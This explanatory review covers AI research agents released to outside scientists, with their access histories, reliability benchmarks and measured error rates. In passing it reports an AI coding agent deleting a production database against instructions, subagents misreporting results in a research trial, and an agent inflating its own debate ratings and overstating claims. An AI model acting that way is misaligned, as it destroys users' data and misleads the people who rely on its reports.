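# Releasing AI Research Agents to Outside Users: Errors, Misuse, Monitoring and Access

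## What is a research agent, and what changes when outsiders use it?

A research agent is an AI system that uses tools such as literature search, program code and scientific databases to carry out several steps of a research task with little supervision. It is built on a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots like ChatGPT. While a chatbot answers one question at a time, a research agent takes a goal, splits it into tasks, works on them for minutes or hours, and returns something a scientist would otherwise have had to make, such as a list of hypotheses, an analysed dataset or a manuscript.

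Developers first tried these systems themselves or with collaborators they had picked. Since 2025, several have admitted outside users, meaning anyone who uses an agent without working for its developer, such as a chemist at a drug company or a doctoral student. For example, a biologist might measure gene expression (how much RNA the cells make from each gene) in brain tissue from young and old mice, then upload the table and ask the agent for findings.

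### From question to report

Kosmos, an agent from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, is a useful example because its developers have described its parts in some detail and have run it on a dataset much like the biologist's. As *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes, the scientist starts a run by supplying a dataset and a research objective. A planning step turns the objective into tasks, up to ten in each cycle. For the biologist, one task might be to compare young and old animals cell type by cell type, and another to look up what is already known about the genes that differ. Copies of an analysis agent do the data tasks by writing and running code in a Jupyter notebook, a document that keeps code and its output side by side. Copies of a literature agent do the reading tasks by searching for papers and going through their full text.

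All these copies produce far more text than a language model can take in at once. In *Kosmos*, the company's launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) attribute the simpler findings of earlier systems to this limit. Kosmos works around it with a shared memory, which its developers call a structured world model. After each cycle, the system adds summaries of the results to this memory and uses it to choose the next cycle's tasks. When the system judges the objective complete, it condenses the memory into three or four reports in which every statement cites either a notebook or a paper. A record that links a result to the code, data and sources that produced it is called its provenance.

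Mitchener and colleagues report that a Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours and on average includes 166 analysis jobs and 36 literature jobs, covering 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. One of their showcase runs used data from 23 mice between 6 and 28 months old to investigate why some neurons are vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos reported that neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where the protein tau first builds up in Alzheimer's disease, express certain genes (the flippases) less as the animals age. Less flippase may leave an "eat me" signal exposed on the cell's surface, and the brain's immune cells may respond by engulfing the neuron. The fall in expression comes from a notebook, and the role of flippases comes from papers. The claim that the fall may lead immune cells to engulf ageing neurons is a synthesis statement, which combines results and does not appear in any single analysis or paper.

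"Little supervision" needs a qualification. In another showcase run, on tau in human brain tissue, the team compared the reports after 8 and 35 cycles and found that the earlier one told a more coherent story. They then wrote new titles and summaries for its discoveries by hand and generated the final report from those. This is reasonable scientific practice, but it means the published example relied partly on human judgment, which the biologist will have to supply herself.

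### What the agents hand over

Agents differ a good deal in what lands on the user's desk, and so in what the user has left to check.

Google's Co-Scientist produces ranked hypotheses but does not perform or analyse experiments, so the biologist would give it a question ("why do these neurons age badly?") where she would give Kosmos a table. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a set of specialised agents, all running on the company's Gemini model, under a supervisor agent that breaks the goal into steps and assigns the work. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones to keep the pool varied. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs an "idea tournament", comparing hypotheses in pairs by simulating a scientific debate between them. An evolution agent refines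 and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and the process repeats. Finally, a meta-review agent uses the debates to write the research proposal that the scientist sees.

The tournament ranks hypotheses with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, and an upset moves more. In the standard version, a player rated A has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) against a player rated B, so a 400-point lead means about ten wins in eleven. The ratings only compare the hypotheses with one another, so the top one could still be false, and the whole pool could be poor.

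Google looked for a link between the ratings and quality. In *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) report that higher-rated answers were more often correct on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, though they note that the ratings are the system's own and rest on no independent ground truth. Seven experts also supplied 15 open research goals, and on 11 of them, human judges preferred Co-Scientist's output to that of other models, in rough agreement with the ratings. This is encouraging, though Gottweis and Natarajan call the sample small. Laboratory work provided firmer evidence. Several drugs that the system proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited cancer cells in culture, although experts guided the system in those trials.

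Kosmos provides analysed data with its reports, as does Biomni, an agent from Stanford University. Technology Networks' *AI Co-Scientist Created To Accelerate Biomedical Research* describes a Biomni user who did almost what our biologist does, uploading more than 450 files of glucose readings, food intake and physical activity and asking for "interesting and plausible hypotheses". In forty minutes, Biomni cleaned, merged and plotted the data and found patterns linking food intake to body temperature. Jure Leskovec, the senior researcher behind Biomni, estimates that the same work would take a human at least 60 hours. The article does not cover whether the patterns were confirmed.

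Anthropic's Claude Science is a workbench that runs on the user's own machines, which can be a laptop, a Linux machine or the lab's computing cluster. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), the user talks to a coordinating agent that has more than 60 ready-made skills and database connections and can start other agents. Each figure comes with its code, its software environment and the conversation that led to it, and a reviewer agent checks citations, numbers and figures during the work. Our biologist could steer the work by asking for another plot or a different threshold, whereas a Kosmos run in its original form left her to wait for the reports.

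The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI presented in 2024, goes furthest by producing complete papers. Mitchener and colleagues describe it as a system that forms hypotheses, runs computational experiments, and writes and reviews manuscripts about the results, all within machine learning research. It could not work with the mouse data, but its users receive a paper, the one product that other people will read without having seen the run.

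OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind fits none of these descriptions neatly, because it is a life sciences model that becomes a research agent only when it has tools. OpenAI pairs it with a plugin that connects Codex, its coding agent, to more than 50 databases and tools (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

### Releases up to December 2026

Access to all of these products has changed since launch. Google began with a programme for selected research organisations and now has a tool called Hypothesis Generation, for which any researcher can register. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias promised in May 2026 to open the tool gradually, with a version for companies in private preview.

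Edison moved the other way, from open access to access by application. At launch, anyone could use Kosmos for $200 a run. Rodriques (2026) then announced in *Building AI-Native Biopharma* a rebuilt Kosmos for drug companies, available on application, and said the old interface would remain only "for a limited time". A biologist who has read about the 2025 product may no longer be able to find it.

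OpenAI first gave access to vetted organisations in the United States, an arrangement it calls trusted access, and later extended this worldwide. On 15 October 2026 it added sponsored access for eligible university groups (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*). Two weeks later, it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for a new version. Citing that document, the news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

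Claude Science opened as a beta to ordinary paying subscribers, and in August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). At the end of October 2026 it was still labeled a beta, and Anthropic had added Windows support alongside macOS and Linux (*Claude Science (beta)*).

| System | First outside access | Latest announced status before December 2026 | Sources |
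|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist (Google) | 19 February 2025, research organisations in a tester programme | Individual researchers by registration, opening gradually from May 2026; company version in private preview | Gottweis and Natarajan; Kohli and Matias |
| Kosmos (Edison Scientific) | 5 November 2025, open to all at $200 a run | Rebuilt version by application since 19 May 2026; old interface for a limited time | Rodriques and Hinks; Rodriques |
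| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | 16 April 2026, vetted US organisations | Approved organisations worldwide since 11 September 2026; version 6 since 30 October | OpenAI; Infobae |
| Claude Science (Anthropic) | 30 June 2026, beta for paying subscribers | Still in beta, on macOS, Windows and Linux (30 October 2026) | Anthropic; Anthropic |

### What outside use changes

A benchmark task has a known solution that a grader can compare with the agent's output, but nobody has one for the biologist's table. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics. A computer can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics immediately and at almost no cost, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Sometimes the data cannot settle the question. In a run on metabolites from cooled mouse brains, Kosmos interpreted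 the data as showing that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues pointed out that the dataset recorded levels at only one moment, while the question required measurements over time.

Developers can check an agent's work by testing it on findings that humans have already made, as in three of the seven Kosmos showcases. The flippase result had no earlier human finding to compare with, and the replication runs asked Edison's own analysis agent to test the claim. All five runs on the original data supported it, as did five on a separate mouse dataset and four of five on human data. The results on new datasets are some evidence for the claim, but five agreeing runs of one agent, with the hoped-for answer in the prompt, are much weaker evidence than agreement among five laboratories. Our biologist starts with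 a single report and no second dataset. When experts checked 102 statements from the system that produced the report for Edison in 2025, about four in five held up.

The developer also no longer sees who is asking. Rodriques and Hinks say that Edison ran Kosmos for its beta users because the interface did not exist yet. The users supplied objectives and judged the output, while people who knew the system well operated it. The favourable estimates from that period, such as six months of researcher time per run, therefore come from runs with expert operators, which an outside user does not have.

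Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a feature in *Nature*, describes a case that shows how much the user's skill can matter. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein whose activity is uncontrolled in most cancers. She and a colleague first spent nearly an hour correcting the system's understanding of the question. It had mistaken the protein clusters they wanted to target for the drug itself, and had assumed that such clusters always switch genes on, when some switch them off. Overnight the system then went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one, which her group found original. Without the corrections, all 108 strategies would have answered the wrong question, and a newcomer to cancer biology might not have noticed. When Pertl later repeated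 the request with a doctoral student's time and budget as constraints, the system returned no viable hypothesis.

Anthropic's product page quotes a "non-computational biologist" who can now run analyses that were previously out of reach. This is a gain, but such a user will find it hard to spot mistakes in the code. It is even harder to judge intent from a prompt, since a vaccine researcher and someone planning harm may ask the same question about a virus. To address this, OpenAI vets organisations and Google uses automatic filters on research goals.

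An agent released to outside users also works with their own data and computers, whereas on a benchmark it works with disposable copies. Claude Science runs where the lab keeps its data and submits jobs to the lab's cluster. The agent asks before it accesses new resources, and the user can revoke a decision. The raw dataset stays on machines the user chooses, but Anthropic processes whatever appears in the prompts and the model's replies. If the biologist's samples came from patients instead of mice, she would want to know which rows of the table were included in those prompts and replies. The rebuilt Kosmos connects to company notebooks, assay results and cloud storage, and scientists can work with it through Slack, Teams and email, so an error or leak there could affect much more than a single analysis.

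Outside users also act on what research agents produce. Manifold Bio, a company that designs tissue-targeting medicines, used Claude Science to nominate the targets for its latest experiments. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used it to build a pipeline that has produced about ten literature reviews, many of them over 100 pages. One review could previously take his team two years. Rodriques says the new Kosmos can help with "go and no-go calls" in drug development, and Edison Scientific has announced that Pfizer will use it to inform critical research decisions. Errors in such work do more harm than lowering a benchmark score. A wrong target wastes months of laboratory work, and later authors may cite a wrong sentence in a review without ever seeing the notebook behind it. The developers know this. Google DeepMind makes users responsible for any decisions they base on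 the output, and OpenAI, as Infobae reports, requires GPT-Rosalind's customers to have a qualified person review results before they inform experiments, publications or major decisions.

Finally, rare errors become regular when many people use an agent. Suppose an agent fails badly once in a thousand runs. A benchmark of 300 tasks has about a 74% chance of missing that failure (0.999 to the power of 300), while 10,000 scientists with one run each would meet it about ten times. False positives also add up within a single project. A mouse has roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and if age affected none of them, a test at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 1,000. Standard statistical corrections deal with this within one analysis, but an average Kosmos run contains 166 analyses, and Rodriques and Hinks say that their own team often runs the system several times on one objective to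 sample the different lines of research it can take. A correction within one analysis does not cover the other 165, or the runs that the biologist looked at and discarded. Rodriques and Hinks also warn that the system often chases findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and that longer runs are more prone to chasing spurious correlations.

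## Why do benchmark scores say so little about reliability in use?

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that an agent solved with one attempt at each. Two agents can both score 80% even if one fails on the same fifth of the tasks every time and the other fails on a different fifth each time, a difference that matters a great deal to users. A badly formatted answer also lowers the score as much as a deleted file does. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding this.

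*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure such differences separately from accuracy. The Princeton University team took its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where good average performance is not enough for a system to be certified. The team released a first version in February 2026 and later added newer models.

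### Four kinds of reliability

The Princeton team divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way when run again under the same conditions. Robustness means that it keeps working when a tool fails or the user words the request differently. Predictability means that its stated confidence is lower when it is about to be wrong. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows. Twelve metrics cover the four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

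| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are across runs |
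| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio when the request has different wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether successes come with higher confidence than failures |
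| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they do occur |

To measure outcome consistency, the team runs each task several times and records the share of successes, p. Each task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0) scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The team chose this measure because it wanted metrics that do not rise automatically with accuracy.

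The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent is right on 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.79, but its confidence doesn't help the biologist choose which of ten reports to check. A second agent, also right on 70% of its tasks, states 95% confidence when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. It scores 0.97, and she can start with the reports marked 30%.

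The team applied these metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 simulated airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. Each model tried each task five times. The team also reworded the requests with the typos and abbreviations of real users, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, it asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

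Accuracy rose substantially over this period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, where the tools and rules are fixed, and barely visible on GAIA, whose open-ended searching is closer to what a research agent does. Recent models are better calibrated and break fewer rules, and most models coped with failing tools, but many lost accuracy when the team merely reworded the request. Discrimination on GAIA did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, which the team attributes to their having more ways to solve a task.

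*New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language summary of the February version of this work, gave outcome consistency scores between 30% and 75%, but readers later found a mistake in the calculation. The corrected version uses the formula above and still finds low outcome consistency across all models.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these problems disappear as accuracy approaches 100%, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. But they put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it. A straight line through their own reliability data would reach 100% in about three years, but they distrust that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. Such low failure rates are also hard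 to measure with so few tasks, and two benchmarks are not enough to show whether agents will reach them.

### What many steps do to a good score

Accuracy requirements are high partly because research agents string many steps together. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so an agent with an excellent score on single steps would fail nearly two tasks in three. An average Kosmos run has 166 analysis jobs, and even if each independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be only 19%.

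In practice, however, errors often cluster, because an agent that misreads the question at the start will get many later steps wrong as a result. In the extreme case, all twenty steps fail together in 5% of runs and never fail otherwise. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and the whole task now also succeeds 95% of the time. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes. Even if errors were independent, an agent that fixed half of them would in effect succeed at each step 97.5% of the time and complete all twenty steps about 60% of the time. A task can also succeed despite a failed step, since a wrong analysis may never feed into the final report.

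Other dependencies make things worse. A benchmark normally gives the agent clean inputs, but in a long run step twelve has to work with whatever step eleven produced. Agents can also lose track of their instructions as a run gets longer, so the 95% measured on a short run may not hold on day three of a long one. The 36% gives a fair idea of how fast small error rates can add up, but it doesn't predict well how any particular agent will perform.

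*EXP-Bench* tests agents on 461 tasks drawn from 51 AI research papers. Agents scored between 20% and 35% on individual parts of an experiment, such as its design or the correctness of its code, but completed only 0.5% of the experiments in full. Four independent parts with success rates in that range would all succeed between 0.2% and 1.5% of the time. The agents tested, such as OpenHands, are well behind current ones, so the gap between partial and full success matters more now than the 0.5% figure.

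Repeated runs raise a similar problem. Take two agents that both average 80%. The first always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. The second has an 80% chance on every task, every time. If a user picks a task at random and runs it five times, the first agent succeeds on all five runs with probability 80%, and the second with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%. Their outcome consistency is 1 and 0.36. (With only five runs per task, the second agent would measure about 0.49 on average, because some tasks come out all correct by luck. A small number of runs makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is.)

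It isn't clear which of the two agents a scientist should prefer. She can learn which tasks the first agent gets wrong and stop giving it those tasks, but running it again will never expose an error, because it will make the same one. With the second agent, she could ask a yes-or-no question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right 94% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent and the answers are simple enough to compare, which long reports with dozens of claims are not. Agreement between runs, as with the five Kosmos runs on the flippase result, is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, since an agent that makes the same error every time will produce matching answers too.

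### Scoring work that has no answer key

All of these calculations assume that someone can mark a run as right or wrong. On τ-bench, a program compares the airline's final database with the correct one, and on GAIA it matches a short answer against a key. These reference answers can be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On those tasks, accuracy was significantly higher and the agents looked better calibrated, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer seems overconfident when the key is wrong.

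A hypothesis about why neurons age can't be checked against an answer key, so a developer needs some substitute. Co-Scientist uses the Elo ratings from its internal debates. Gottweis and Natarajan checked these ratings on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, and found that they were linked to correct answers. This suggests only that the debates tend to favour the right answer when it is one of the options. With an open research goal, the right answer may not be among the hypotheses debated, and a false hypothesis can win by being plausible and well argued.

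The system also revises its hypotheses to raise their ratings. Gottweis and Natarajan report that the ratings rise the longer Co-Scientist runs, until its output overtakes the best guesses of unassisted human experts. It is hard to know how much of this rise is progress, because hypotheses selected and rewritten to win debates between copies of one model will tend to win them, whether or not they are closer to the truth. Experts' preferences roughly agreed with the ratings, which is some reassurance, but those experts were also judging untested proposals.

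Laboratory results would be a better measure than Elo ratings, and Google had a few. Besides the leukaemia drugs, Co-Scientist proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, and treatments aimed at them showed promising activity in human liver organoids (small three-dimensional tissue cultures). Google did not check the Elo ratings against these results. That would require testing both low-rated and high-rated hypotheses in the laboratory to see whether the high-rated ones succeed more often. Tests of a few favoured proposals can show that the system has some good ideas, but not that its ranking identifies them.

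In a third trial, Google came closer to testing Co-Scientist against a known answer. Its collaborators had discovered, but not yet published, how a family of mobile genetic elements comes to be present in many species of bacteria. When they asked Co-Scientist, it proposed the mechanism they had already confirmed by experiment, in which the elements interact with the tails of various bacterial viruses and so reach a wider range of hosts. One success on one chosen question is weak evidence of the system's success rate. Still, unpublished findings are a good source of test questions, because an agent can't recall the answer from its training data or look it up.

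### Two research questions, two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, and the paper's original authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other presented a detector for models that work on tables, designed to identify distribution shift, which occurs when a model meets data unlike its training data.

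For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received its own virtual machine, web access, credits for graphics processors and $3,000 to spend on model use. Each agent had five days, which the team extended to six when both submitted drafts that they themselves rated below the acceptance bar. The team also patched a bug in the agent software and asked for a more readable rewrite.

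The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors instead. Both original authors were impressed by the literature reviews and found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas.

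Both papers were then rejected. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methodological choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

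The logs show that each agent started from reasonable ideas, tested them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets, and gave up on them when the tests failed. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper about its negative result. The team had supplied an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both had used less than half of their model budget.

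The agents misjudged what their experiments could support, and a benchmark of separate tasks would probably not have caught this. The individual experiments ran, the code reproduced the results, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data in the final papers. Subagents did misreport results five times, but the main agent caught it each time. Our biologist could likewise receive a bug-free notebook that concludes from a handful of cells that age has no effect.

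Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same question themselves, so they may have been harsher than a stranger would be. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of their core team are publicly sceptical of runaway AI progress, which could affect how they read the logs. The AI reviewer made many of the same complaints, which is evidence against reviewer bias, but the team notes that it saw only bad papers and might reject good ones too. A better agent set-up might also have done better, so the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a real dataset, where the first had relied almost entirely on synthetic shifts, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and again contributed nothing new.

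The result is solid for these two questions and these models, and suggestive for others. Both questions come from machine learning, where an agent can run its own experiments, and the team could not try Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic limits what that model will do in AI research. The team plans follow-up runs with newer models and more papers. These could well go better, in which case the rejections would soon be out of date.

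### What benchmarks are still good for

Each shadow evaluation takes days of computing, thousands of dollars and a careful review by somebody who has spent months on the same question, which is why Kirgis and colleagues managed only two. Nobody could repeat that for fifteen models every time a developer releases a new one. An automatic verifier gives every model the same test at little cost, and anyone can rerun it to check the result. Its fixed criterion also keeps human graders' tastes from affecting the scores. Kirgis and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary, which seems right. A low benchmark score is more informative than a high one, because an agent that cannot get an experiment to run will not answer a research question either.

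Benchmarks can also measure more than they usually do. Most of the Princeton metrics need no new tasks or answer keys. Running every task five times instead of once measures outcome consistency, and rewording the requests measures prompt robustness. Asking the agent afterwards how confident it is takes almost no extra work. Rabanser and colleagues also want benchmarks to generate fresh variants of their tasks, which makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers, and evaluators to repeat the tests over time, since tools and databases change after release. A laboratory could run a small version of these tests by giving the agent an old dataset with a known answer several times and wording the request in several ways.

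These additions also have limits. The Princeton study covers two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, relies on a language model to judge safety, and includes no scientific research tasks. Consistency is also not always desirable, since a hypothesis generator that returned the same ideas on every run would score perfectly but be of little use for brainstorming. And an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated on tasks very unlike a user's own. To learn how often it is wrong on the user's tasks, someone has to check the claims in the reports it writes for scientists one at a time.

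## How often are released research agents wrong?

Edison Scientific had experts do this kind of checking on Kosmos in 2025. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, literature review or synthesis. Expert scientists then marked each statement "Supported" or "Refuted" without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. They judged data-analysis statements by analysing the same dataset themselves, and literature statements by searching the literature themselves.

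Overall, 79.4% of the statements held up. The paper gives only percentages, but only one set of whole-number counts adds up to 102 and matches them all.

| Statement type | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

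The last column shows Wilson intervals. If a share p of n statements held up, the interval contains every true rate π that would make that result unsurprising, meaning |p − π| ≤ 1.96 × √(π(1 − π)/n). With only 19 synthesis statements, the interval is so wide that Kosmos's interpretations could be wrong anywhere from a quarter to nearly two-thirds of the time. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real, though, since a standard comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01.

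### What "supported" meant

Edison's instructions to the experts show that the three rates measure different things. A data analysis claim could pass even if the expert's numbers differed from Kosmos's, as long as its central idea was still supported. One expert rejected a strong correlation between a type of membrane fat and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, because the agent had "somehow mixed up values for some of the mice". In the expert's own analysis, the correlation was weak and not significant. A literature statement could pass even if the evidence for some parts was inconclusive.

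The experts judged synthesis statements without doing any analysis. Edison gave them a summary of the context, told them to assume it was correct, and asked whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it. So 57.9% is the share of interpretations that follow from their premises, which can also be wrong. If an interpretation rests on one data analysis and one literature finding, and errors are independent, the success rates above imply that the chance that both premises and the inference hold is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

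Experts could also answer "Unsure". If they did so because a statement was malformed or incomplete, Edison clarified it and asked again for a definite verdict. This is a reasonable way to finish an evaluation, but users get the unclarified statements, and the methods section doesn't include the number of statements clarified. Other parts of the design could make Kosmos look worse than it is, since an expert might overlook a paper that supports a claim or make a different but equally defensible choice in the analysis. The study also had no human comparison, so it isn't clear how many statements in a careful postdoc's report would pass the same evaluation.

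### The weakest category is the one readers act on

In their launch announcement, Rodriques and Hinks wrote that 79.4% of Kosmos's "conclusions" are accurate. Most scientists would take a conclusion to mean a statement about what the results mean together, and 57.9% of those statements were accurate. Our biologist might well plan an experiment because of the synthesis statement about immune cells engulfing the neurons, but she is unlikely to plan one because a single gene's expression fell with age.

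In one of the rejected interpretations, Kosmos concluded that the brains of cooled mice were remodelling their membranes to cope with the cold, because polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a class of membrane lipids in those mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. The expert pointed out that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect the membrane. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that many of the wrong interpretations come from mistaking statistical significance for scientific importance, a weakness that Rodriques and Hinks warned users about. The evaluators also noted that Kosmos often overstates its claims.

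A run produces three or four discoveries, each containing about 25 claims. If the overall error rate held, a typical run would contain 15 to 20 wrong claims among 75 to 100, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably identify them.

### Why three reports say less than 102 statements

The intervals in the table assume that each statement is right or wrong independently of the others, but statements from the same report share a dataset and often a notebook. The 25 claims in a discovery come from only eight or nine agent jobs, about three per job. If the agent mixes up the mice in one job, several claims will probably be wrong.

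Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements per report and ρ measures how strongly statements in the same report tend to be right or wrong together. Here m averages 34. Even a small ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of 2.65, so the 102 statements carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the overall interval widens from 71–86% to about 64–89%. With a ρ of 0.1, it would be about 60–91%. Three reports are too few to estimate ρ well, so these values are only illustrations, but the true uncertainty is almost certainly larger than the table shows.

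Three reports also cover very little of science, and all three came from the version of Kosmos that Edison launched in November 2025. Edison has since rebuilt the product, so its current error rate could be quite different.

### Two outside users test Kosmos against chance

Soon after the launch, two researchers without ties to Edison ran Kosmos on three public radiation biology datasets and tested the findings it reported (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025, *When AI Does Science*). Humza Nusrat works at Henry Ford Health in Detroit, and Omar Nusrat at Toronto Metropolitan University.

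They compared each claim with a null model, a simulation of what chance alone would produce. If Kosmos claimed that five particular genes predict some response, they first measured how well those genes predicted it. Then they drew 10,000 random sets of five genes from the same data and measured each set the same way. The empirical p-value is the share of random sets that did at least as well. An ordinary significance test checks only whether a correlation differs from zero. In gene expression data many genes rise and fall together, so a large number of them will correlate with almost anything. The null model instead tests whether Kosmos's genes do better than randomly chosen genes.

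| Kosmos's claim | Data | Observed | Random genes or sets that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA-damage genes predicts the p53 response to radiation | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| OGT predicts how strongly radiation represses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation induces another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
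| A 12-gene signature predicts recurrence of prostate cancer (ranking of patients) | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% | Uncertain |
| The same signature (size of the effect) | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% | Uncertain |

The first claim was about p53, a protein that switches on protective genes when DNA breaks. Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would respond more strongly through p53. Nusrat and Nusrat found a weak correlation in the opposite direction. But the data covered only four cell lines, which can be ranked in 24 ways. Of these rankings, 18 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share found with random gene sets. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 rankings (8%), so this dataset could neither establish the claim at the usual 5% threshold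 nor refute it. "Unsupported" would be a fairer verdict, though presenting a pattern in four data points as a discovery is still a serious mistake for an agent.

For the breast cancer claims, Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response to radiation varied most between cell lines, sorted them into three groups, and used the most repressed and most induced groups. About a third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. Only about 39 of 10,000 random genes matched CDO1, which Nusrat and Nusrat call a well-supported discovery.

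That seems a little generous. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the data for genes with strong correlations, the gene was bound to look unusual when tested on the same data. The result shows that Kosmos reported a real pattern in these 16 cell lines, but showing that the pattern is general would require testing other cell lines.

The 12-gene signature is a score that should be higher in patients whose prostate cancer returns sooner after treatment. Its concordance index of 0.613 means that, in a random pair of patients, the one whose cancer returns first has the higher score about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.66% of random signatures did as well. Its hazard ratio of 2.46, which measures how much the risk of recurrence rises with the score, would pass an ordinary significance test (p = 0.007), but more than a third of random signatures had an effect at least as large.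 Nusrat and Nusrat suspect that the signature mostly tracks how fast tumour cells divide, as many gene sets do. The two results can also differ because the hazard ratio, unlike the concordance index, depends on how widely the score varies between patients.

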